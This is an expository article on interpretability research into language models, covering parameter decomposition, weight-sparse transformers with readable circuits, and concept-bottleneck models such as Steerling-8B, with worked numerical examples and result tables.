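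When a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, adding three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn, whatever the starting day. An autoencoder could instead assign a separate feature to each day. The features would have clear labels, but explaining how the model adds days would take a table of 49 combinations of a starting day and a number of days to add. Even if every entry were correct, a reader could miss that adding days is a rotation.

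Claude 3.5 Haiku may add 36 and 59 by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately, since its attribution graph has a path for each. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this a lookup-table feature.

Features of this kind are necessary because a single feature can't detect a particular sum directly from separate information about the two numbers. Suppose a feature's score is u(a) + v(b), and the feature is active when the score is above zero. If it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which equal 5, those two scores add up to a positive number. The scores for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 add up to the same number, so the feature must also be active for at least one of them, even though neither equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, just as the valve network needed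 a second neuron.

Inhibiting the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digit came from adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for 9 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the answer was 91. The model does seem to compute the last digit on a separate path, but this simple explanation doesn't predict every result.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, instead describe addition using a few low-dimensional patterns. Some of these repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and the model keeps most of its ability to add when only these patterns remain. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their features may not be the most compact way to divide up the computation, and that some periodic features may be by-products of these patterns. But they found important features that the repeating patterns can't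 describe, such as one for numbers that start with 95. Each account may describe part of the mechanism.

One possible fix is to let a dictionary entry cover a plane or a larger subspace instead of a single direction. *When Trees Are Not Enough* cites a 2026 proposal for such "subspace-aware" autoencoders. An entry for the days of the week could then represent the whole circle. To explain that entry, researchers would have to label it and also describe where each day lies on the circle and how the network moves between days.

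## Decomposing the weights themselves

Autoencoders and transcoders describe a network's activations, but the network computes with its weights. A transcoder is only a substitute for an MLP layer, so finding a "Texas" feature in it doesn't show which of the original weights perform the same function. This makes it hard to change the model by editing its weights, or to predict what it will do with unfamiliar text.

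Some researchers therefore try to split up the weights, which is called parameter decomposition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may depend on small contributions to the weights of many neurons in several layers, so no single neuron or layer corresponds to it. If someone could subtract exactly those contributions, the network would lose the fact but behave as before on every prompt that doesn't depend on it.

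### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for components that meet four requirements:

- The components add up to the network's original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them for any one input.
- Any set of components that includes the needed ones is enough to reproduce the network's output on that input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

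The rule that any such set must be enough is strict because it counts components as needed even when their effects cancel out. Suppose one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so that test alone would suggest that the network needs neither. But removing just one shifts the output by 3, so under this rule the network needs both.

Without this rule, a researcher could satisfy the first two requirements with a lookup table that has no connection to how the network works. For every text in the training data, they could invent a component that produces the right output for that text by itself, then add a last component that makes the total equal the original weights. The rule excludes this table because leaving the components for other texts in place would ruin the output.

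The rule also lets us combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model's answer to one prompt and a second set explains its answer to another, the two sets together should reproduce both answers.

### Splitting a small matrix by hand

The newer methods build everything from rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is the product of two lists of numbers, u and v. Given an input x, it multiplies v and x entry by entry, adds up the results to get a single number, and outputs that multiple of u. It therefore responds to one direction in its input and adds one direction to its output. The aim is to write each weight matrix as a sum of such pieces:

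W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The earlier example of superposition stored three features in two dimensions, using a weight matrix with rows (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0.87, −0.87). Splitting this matrix by column gives three rank-one pieces, one per feature. If only the second feature is present, the input is (0, 1, 0), and the pieces for the other two features output zero, so removing those pieces, wholly or partly, does not change the matrix's output.

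Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. It uses perpendicular directions, so a matrix with two rows yields at most two pieces. Splitting the matrix by row is one valid answer here.

| Feature present | Output | Column pieces needed | SVD pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 2 |
| Third | (−0.5, −0.87) | 1 | 2 |

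SVD gives fewer pieces, but neither belongs to a particular feature. SVD depends only on the matrix, while parameter decomposition also depends on which inputs occur and on what the rest of the network does with the matrix's output. Parameter decomposition can also find more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

More pieces aren't always better. Suppose the next matrix passes the two numbers on unchanged, and each feature gets its own piece, wwᵀ, where w is the feature's direction. For the input (−0.5, 0.87), the second feature's piece alone gives the correct output. Keeping all three pieces makes the output 1.5 times as large as it should be, and keeping only the first and second gives (−1, 0.87), which points in the wrong direction. The correct decomposition has two pieces that the network uses together. Transcoders allow such narrow pieces, which is one reason their features split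 as the dictionary grows.

### How training finds the pieces

Nobody could split a real weight matrix by hand, so researchers train the pieces with gradient descent. They also train a second network that predicts how much each piece matters for a given input. This prediction, the piece's causal importance g, lies between 0 and 1. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The second network predicts g for every piece.
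2. The training program multiplies each piece by a mask, m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 can keep any share of its strength, including none.
3. The original network runs with these altered weights, and the loss increases with the difference between its output and the normal one.
4. The loss also increases with the values of g, which pushes them towards zero.

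In the example, suppose the second feature is present but its piece has a g of 0.4. The mask can be anywhere between 0.4 and 1. The squared error averages 0.12 if r is random and is 0.36 in the worst case. Raising g to 1 removes the error. The other two pieces cause no error at any setting, so the penalty drives their g to zero.

### From attributions to worst-case ablations

The first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, came from Apollo Research in January 2025. Braun and colleagues estimated each component's importance from gradients, the slopes that backpropagation computes, and kept only the k components with the highest scores. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models with a small error, but it had serious practical problems. Every component was as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components took 1,000 times the network's memory. Researchers had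 to choose k in advance, although they wouldn't normally know how many components a network uses. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the rank-one pieces, the learned importance values and the random masks. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it can be described with 3,840 numbers. The method also removed the need to choose k and replaced the gradient estimates with actual ablations.

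The stochastic method also gave more accurate results on toy models. On a model that stores five features in two dimensions, the earlier attribution-based method made the pieces about 10% too small, while the stochastic method came within 1% of the correct size. When the researchers inserted a matrix that passes the model's two hidden values on unchanged, the stochastic method found the expected five pieces for the features and two for the extra matrix. The attribution-based method failed on this model.

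A harder test used a network that approximates 100 nonlinear functions with only 50 neurons. The stochastic method split the first weight matrix into 100 pieces, one per function, each connected to many neurons. Heimersheim worries that networks may perform more computations than they have neurons. At least in this toy network, decomposing the weights can separate the functions even though individual neurons don't correspond to them.

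The attribution-based method had split the second weight matrix into about 100 parts, while the stochastic method found 50 pieces that act as a single unit. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey blame the earlier result on a bad choice of k, though they were originally unsure which result was right. Their stochastic method also depends on a setting, the strength of the penalty on g. When the penalty was too weak, several pieces responded to the same function, and when it was too strong, the method broke the single unit into too many pieces.

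Random masks were too weak a test for language models. Suppose 100 pieces judged unneeded each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Random masks typically change the total by only about 0.3, because most of the shifts cancel. Removing just the 50 downward shifts raises it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, they could find combinations of ablations that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

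Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for the most damaging masks and trains the pieces to withstand them. The search adjusts the masks step by step in whichever direction increases the error, but it can't change the masks of pieces with a g of 1.

The 2026 method also discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs, which a single rank-one matrix can sometimes do. It adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece matters. A piece that matters on 500 tokens adds 500 × log₂(501), or about 4,480, to the penalty. Two pieces that matter on 250 tokens each add about 3,990 together, so training favours splitting the piece in two.

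### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They split all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and the trained decomposition used 9,972. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, mattered for each token.

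The next table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model's predictions. In the last column, 10% means that the reconstruction predicts text only as well as the original model did after 10% of its training.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Randomly masked pieces | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
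| Only pieces with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the pieces with g above zero lowers the typical probability of the right token from 6.7% to 5.3%. The drop is modest, but most of a language model's training goes into improvements of about this size. The 205 pieces therefore capture much of what the model does with a typical token but omit much of what it learned late in training.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared the pieces with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active parts, the pieces increased the loss less than ordinary transcoders did, under three ways of counting those parts. But this comparison favours the pieces, because their training rewards accurate final predictions, while ordinary transcoders learn to match each layer's output.

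When the researchers trained transcoders on final predictions too, the advantage disappeared, but another difference emerged. In one version of the test, each transcoder receives its input from the original model, while in the other it receives the earlier transcoders' output, including their errors. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that each replace one layer.

| Method | Inputs from the original model | Inputs with earlier errors |
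|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Pieces of the weights | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders are more accurate than the pieces under the conditions they were trained for, but they fail badly under the others. They seem to have learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the MLP layers. The pieces are much more dependable, which matters more than peak accuracy to someone who wants to know what each layer does.

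The pieces also tend not to split when more are available. Training always used about 6,500 to 7,000 pieces (counted slightly differently from above) when the number available ranged from half to four times the original. The number of transcoder features in use, however, rose roughly in line with dictionary size. A language model judged whether the texts that activate a part have something in common, and it rated the pieces about as coherent as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored cases where g was below 0.1.

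### Attention across several heads

Unlike transcoders, parameter decomposition also covers attention. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by applying a query matrix to the current token and a key matrix to the earlier one. Parameter decomposition splits each matrix into a sum of pieces, so the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of query and key pieces. In the model's second layer, training used 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which makes 720 pairs per head.

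Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but most of these pieces have weights in all six of the layer's heads. One query piece and one key piece, both active on almost every token, make the heads attend to recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been attending strongly to them. Ablating any other query piece made no noticeable difference. This is good evidence that a single mechanism spans several heads, so studying one head would reveal only part of it.

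Another query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only if an earlier token activates one of two key pieces, one that responds to "it" and one that responds mainly to "there" and "here". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems". The mechanism is crude and sometimes connects "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. It is mostly in one head, with a smaller part in a second, so not every attention mechanism is spread across many heads.

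### Why the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the trained pieces fixed and searched for the smallest set that preserves this one prediction. They searched twice, first with random and worst-case ablations of the pieces outside the set, then with all of those pieces removed at once.

| Pieces in the circuit | Probability of "her", all others removed | Others randomly masked | Others masked in a damaging way |
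|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 99.9% | 44.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 96.9% | under 0.05% |

The six-piece circuit is easy to read. Four pieces carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb and promote pronouns that could follow it. Ablating one of the four changes the full model's top prediction to "his".

But the small circuit can't be the full explanation, since it gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does. The pieces it omits must include some that raise the probability of other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits are also too small because researchers found them without testing damaging combinations of ablations.

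Such combinations may never arise when the model runs normally, so whether the test is fair depends on what one wants to explain. Six pieces are enough to produce "her", and they also produce it for "The lady lost". But they don't explain why the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Even with the 150-piece circuit, that probability drops to 44.3% under damaging ablations, and the researchers don't try to explain the whole circuit.

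They repeated the experiment with "The prince lost", for which the model predicts "his". The larger circuit had 160 pieces and shared 95 with the one for the princess. The six-piece version contained nothing specifically male, and it still predicted "his" when the researchers used it on the princess prompt. The model may therefore treat "his" as the default and switch to "her" only when something in the text indicates a woman.

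### Editing the model by hand

If a piece does one job, changing it should affect that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its input direction but replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o". Without further training, the edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, while colons elsewhere kept their usual role.

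Goodfire's *Paper Summary* presents this as evidence that the method finds real mechanisms in the model. The researchers also produced the same behaviour with LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that trains a small addition to the weights. With only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby text but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer on both. The researchers say they chose emoticons because the model had several pieces devoted almost entirely to them. The edit shows that someone can predict what changing a piece will do, but it does not yet show that this is the best way to edit a model.

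### Decomposing only the part of interest

Splitting a whole model takes a lot of compute, and many questions concern only a small part of what it does. Running the method on only the relevant texts takes less, but it doesn't constrain how the pieces behave on other inputs. In the three-feature example, if only the second feature appears in the data, a piece of the second matrix has to pass that feature on correctly but could distort the other two in any way.

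Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) avoid this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by training on two streams of text. For the texts of interest, a few rank-one pieces alone must reproduce the model's output. For all other texts, a catch-all component containing the rest of the weights stays on. In a toy model like the three-feature example, the method recovers one piece that passes the chosen feature on unchanged and leaves everything else in the catch-all.

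In July 2026 they applied this to the same four-layer model, targeting CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 pieces using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model made only of these pieces behaved much like the original on CSS but failed on everything else, mostly predicting "the" for English text. Some pieces were surprisingly specific, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python.

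Vigouroux and Sharkey also studied a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its token tables. The model had memorised two lines that programmers often write, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The method found 248 pieces for these lines. Ablating the pieces specific to one line erased it and had almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np".

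The swap is stronger evidence than the erasure, because the training tests the effect of removing pieces but not of rearranging them. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried to swap only these two pairs, so the success doesn't look like the best of many attempts. But a short memorised phrase is easy to isolate. Knowledge about the world would probably be much harder, because a model may use it in thousands of different sentences.

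Targeted decomposition can also miss one of two mechanisms that do the same job, leaving it in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two attention layers that could each copy a number, and the method overlooked many of the duplicate pieces. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS results. Deleting every piece found for some dangerous knowledge could therefore leave a working copy in the model.

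The pieces also depend on the choice of texts. In the four-layer model, the targeted method found 77 pieces for the two import lines, while the full decomposition used 1,708 for the same prompts. Pieces that are always active together in a narrow set of texts can merge into one, even if they have different functions in other texts.

### Cost, tuning and repeatability

The largest language model fully decomposed in this line of work is tiny by current standards, and Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing the leading models would require several orders of magnitude more scale. The network that predicts which pieces matter adds to the computation required. Based on its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Nobody has explained how this network works either, though the ablations check its predictions.

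The method takes a lot of tuning. For each new model, researchers usually have to adjust the sparsity penalty, the learning rate, and the separate learning rate of the search for damaging masks. If the sparsity penalty is too high, the decomposition stops reproducing the model, and if it is too low, too many pieces are active at once. Researchers also have no settled measure of whether a piece is simple, and Bushnaq and colleagues regard rank and frequency of use as stand-ins.

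The third requirement holds only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical, to measure how far masks moved the model's predictions from the original. Random masks gave about 0.24. A 20-step search for more damaging masks raised this to 0.83, and a 320-step search raised it to 40. They don't aim for perfect resistance to such searches, because a long enough one can exploit tiny shifts that cancel in ordinary use, like those in the 100-piece example. But they have no clear rule for how much resistance is enough.

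Repeating the full decomposition from different random starting points gives noticeably different pieces. The best matches between runs had an average similarity of 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions (1 means identical), compared with about 0.13 before training. Ordinary transcoders were more consistent, scoring 0.81, and cross-layer transcoders scored 0.61, but transcoders trained on final predictions scored slightly lower than the pieces.

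Some of this variation is harmless. In the three-feature example, any two perpendicular directions can make up the matrix that passes its input on unchanged, so two runs could choose different pairs and both be right. Grouping pieces that work together should remove such differences, but it raised the agreement between whole pieces only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping method was not carefully tuned, so this result isn't conclusive. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be many equally good decompositions of the same network. If so, a piece can be useful for predicting a model's behavior or editing the model even if other equally good decompositions don't include it.

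Finally, we can know the pieces without knowing how they interact. The circuit diagrams for "her" summarise each connection as a single gradient-based number, which holds only for that prompt and can be misleading where attention is already close to its maximum. The pieces still interact through the network's nonlinear functions, so the effect of one can depend on another. Bushnaq and colleagues have preliminary evidence that these interactions are simpler than they could have been, but haven't yet worked out what the interactions compute.

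## Language models trained to be readable, and what it costs

Researchers can change how a network is trained so that readable parts form in the first place, as they do when they fit an additive model to tabular data. Otherwise, anyone who takes apart the finished network has to work with whatever structure training happened to produce. Barez and colleagues list several ways to train for readability, including keeping features, weights or attention sparse and making predictions depend on concepts that people have named.

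### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one entry in the stream's running list of numbers). In the sparse models, a neuron connects to only a few channels, so spreading one concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections.

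Each training step begins with an ordinary update of all the weights. The program then keeps a limited number of weights in each matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. If it kept two weights from a matrix holding 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, the matrix would become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The model starts out dense, and the number of weights kept falls over the first half of training.

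Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every neuron and channel a switch. Switching a part off fixes it at its average activation over the training text. Gradient descent sets the switches to keep as few parts on as possible while the model still does the task. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, at which the model typically gives the right token a probability of 86%.

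Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar loss on ordinary code. Gao and colleagues also tried ablating only the circuit, and the model did much worse on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

### How one model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single quotation marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

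1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Suppose the second neuron's value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one. If the head puts 90% of its attention on the opening mark and the other tokens contribute nothing, its output is +0.9 for a double mark and −0.9 for a single one. A positive output favours a double closing mark, and a negative output favours a single closing mark.

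A second circuit shows how such an explanation can be used to predict a model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so the method works. In a text of 40 tokens, two open brackets average only 0.05, so the circuit should wrongly close the list with one.

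Gao and colleagues found that the full model makes this mistake on long lists, and that dense models of similar capability also fail on them. They could also make the full model close a simple list twice by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. These results are strong evidence for the explanation, because it predicted errors on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

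Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to work out. The main parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and Gao and colleagues think that circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

### When pruning invents a circuit

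*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks, but the advantage was weaker on a third.

Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with "he" and "she". Training would not have taught the model the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have built a circuit for it from parts that serve other functions.

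Another task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. In the sentences Drori used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it almost no probability.

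Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Most of these experiments also set the switched-off parts to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than the evidence for the 16-fold figure, because Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's predictions on the unpruned model, while the figure depends on pruning throughout.

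### The frontier and its price

Gao and colleagues measure capability by the loss on ordinary code and readability by the average number of connections in the task circuits. For a model of a given size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. The best combinations of loss and circuit size form a frontier.

In the experiments, larger models achieved both lower loss and smaller circuits. If a model has twice as many neurons but the same number of nonzero weights, each neuron has half as many connections on average, and there is more room to give each concept its own neuron. Training on more text also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

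The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for both training and use, as dense models of comparable capability. Much of this difference arises because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on scattered numbers, so it is often faster to multiply by all the zeros than to skip them.

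Some of the waste is avoidable, since many neurons stop responding to anything during training. But Gao and colleagues don't expect this kind of model to ever be as efficient as dense ones, and they haven't kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

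### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could help explain a dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one and connected them with bridges. Before each attention and MLP layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the opposite direction. Training rewards accurate translation and matching the dense model's usual output when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

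In one test, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's "type of mark" channel to the value it would have for a single mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

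The tests suggest that a readable channel in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but they don't establish that the two models compute it in the same way. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and propose using bridges to study narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, instead of trying to explain a whole frontier model.

### Explaining one weight at a time

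Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people can explain a single weight across all the text a model handles, without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write up to 100 short descriptions of what those tokens had in common. Each description was also a small program, so a computer could check exactly where it applied.

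A good description has to pass two checks. The first, called recovery, turns the weight back on only where the description applies:

recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss with the weight off everywhere)

The second, called inverse, uses the same formula but turns the weight on only where the description doesn't apply. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.00040. If turning it on only where the description applies leaves a rise of 0.00004, recovery is 90%. If turning it on everywhere else instead leaves a rise of 0.00038, inverse is 5%. To pass, a description needs recovery of at least 75% and inverse of at most 25%, and it can't apply to more than half of all tokens.

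The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column gives results for the strictest test, which requires a description to hold up reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
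| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

(The study's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which doesn't match these results.)

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. On the strictest test, sparse training raised the share of explainable weights about sixfold. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because few weights in the dense models had a large effect on their own, and small effects are hard to distinguish from noise.

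Many of the descriptions are very simple. One weight in the code model matters only on the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, whose descriptions include one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. So a weight can have a more specific role than the neuron it feeds.

Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some may have a clear role that these programs can't express, such as responding to any mention of a person. Switching the language model that writes the descriptions also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the models being tested stayed the same. A reader can learn from a passing description when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the computation.

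### Concept bottlenecks and how they leak

Sparse training leaves people to work out what each part of a model means, whereas a concept bottleneck model uses concepts that are named from the start. It first scores the input for each concept, then predicts the answer from those scores, often with a weighted sum. For example, a model might score a film review for "praises the acting" and "complains about the length" and use the two scores to predict the star rating. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that people can inspect and correct these scores while the model is in use.

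The list of concepts may leave out something important. If the reviewer loved the music and no concept covers music, the model can't use that praise. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability to such gaps. Designers can add a second channel, without named concepts, to carry the missing information, but the model may then rely on that channel instead of the named ones.

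Information can also leak through the named concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, though someone reading the explanation would see only "sports". Suppose the model scores "sports" at 0.99 for articles about men's sport and 0.91 for articles about women's. Both scores correctly indicate that the article is about sport. But if the next step multiplies the score by 50, the gap of 0.08 becomes a gap of 4 in the score for the next word, enough to make "he" about 55 times as likely relative to the alternatives.

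### Steerling-8B

Researchers have only recently begun to build large language models around concepts, according to *From Found to Designed* (2026). *Concept Layers* (2025) proposes adding layers of named concepts to an existing language model. Madsen and colleagues at the AI company Guide Labs instead trained a concept-based model, Steerling-8B, from scratch. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always generating text from left to right.

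Guide Labs first built a library of over 33,000 concepts and trained a separate model to label the training text with them. Steerling's transformer works in the usual way until its last step, where the model splits the final list of activations, h, into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and it learns the unnamed ones on its own during training. A token's score is a weighted sum of the entries in h, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept added to it.

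The three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were meaningless, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. How much the model relies on each part matters more. Randomly dropping the remainder during training discourages the model from relying on it.

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the token scores. This figure includes unnamed concepts, so named ones account for less. The measure also ignores signs. If named concepts add 3 to a score, unnamed ones subtract 2 and the remainder adds 1, concepts account for 5/6 of the total size, or 83%, even though the remainder contributes half of the final score of 2.

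The names seem reasonable. In a blind test, people rated how well labels fitted a concept's most typical words. The library's labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels that other people had written. But the test can't show whether a concept also carries hidden information. To limit such leakage, the training program sometimes replaced the model's concept scores with the correct labels. It phased this out towards the end of training, because no such labels exist when people use the model.

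Removing the remainder would force every prediction through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from about 36% to 31%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost half its advantage over chance. They kept the remainder.

It is harder to tell how much the concepts lower the scores of Steerling-8B itself. It averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six older open models of similar size average 57.8%. After further training to follow instructions, it averages 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five comparable models. Madsen and colleagues point out that the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The models also differ in their data and design, so the effect of the concepts could be larger or smaller than these gaps.

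Madsen and colleagues provide a better comparison by training smaller models both with and without concepts. They conclude that concepts impose a small penalty that stays the same as models grow, but they express it as a change in how quickly loss falls as compute increases. For diffusion models, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11% without concepts and 15% with them. If these rates held, models with concepts would eventually be better. Madsen and colleagues offer a more plausible explanation, that the concept library overwhelms the smallest models. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone but only 4% in Steerling-8B. The results are encouraging for larger models, but they don't measure the penalty at 8 billion parameters.

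### The cost in each case

Researchers can train a readable model and a black box on the same tabular data and compare their errors. Few of the language-model projects allow such a direct comparison.

| Approach | Readability gained | Cost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | Circuits about 16 times smaller on simple coding tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Dense models of similar capability |
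| Bridges | Two readable changes carried over to a dense model | No loss of capability in the dense model; no figure for the extra compute | The dense model itself |
| Single-weight explanations | 9.6% of nonzero weights explained, up from 1.5% | No figure given | Dense model with the same architecture |
| Concept model without a remainder | All of each prediction passes through concepts | 5 points on HellaSwag | Same model with a remainder |
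| Steerling-8B | 87.6% of the size of token scores comes from concepts | No direct figure; 6 points below other open models on average | Six models with more training compute |

The two main approaches also differ in how much of the computation people can follow. In a sparse transformer, a researcher can sometimes trace a computation all the way from the input tokens to the answer. Steerling's concepts describe only the last step, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the layers that produce those concepts. A user can see that the concept "sports" raised a word's score, but not why the model detected "sports", because the detection happens inside an ordinary transformer.

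## Testing whether the parts are real and whether knowing them helps

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions. If a check fails, either the description was wrong or the network was split in the wrong places. The checks vary a lot in strength, and a wrong description can pass the weaker ones.

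### From labels to proofs

Sounding right is the weakest evidence for a label. If someone reads the examples that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature "legal language", they have a hypothesis but haven't tested it.

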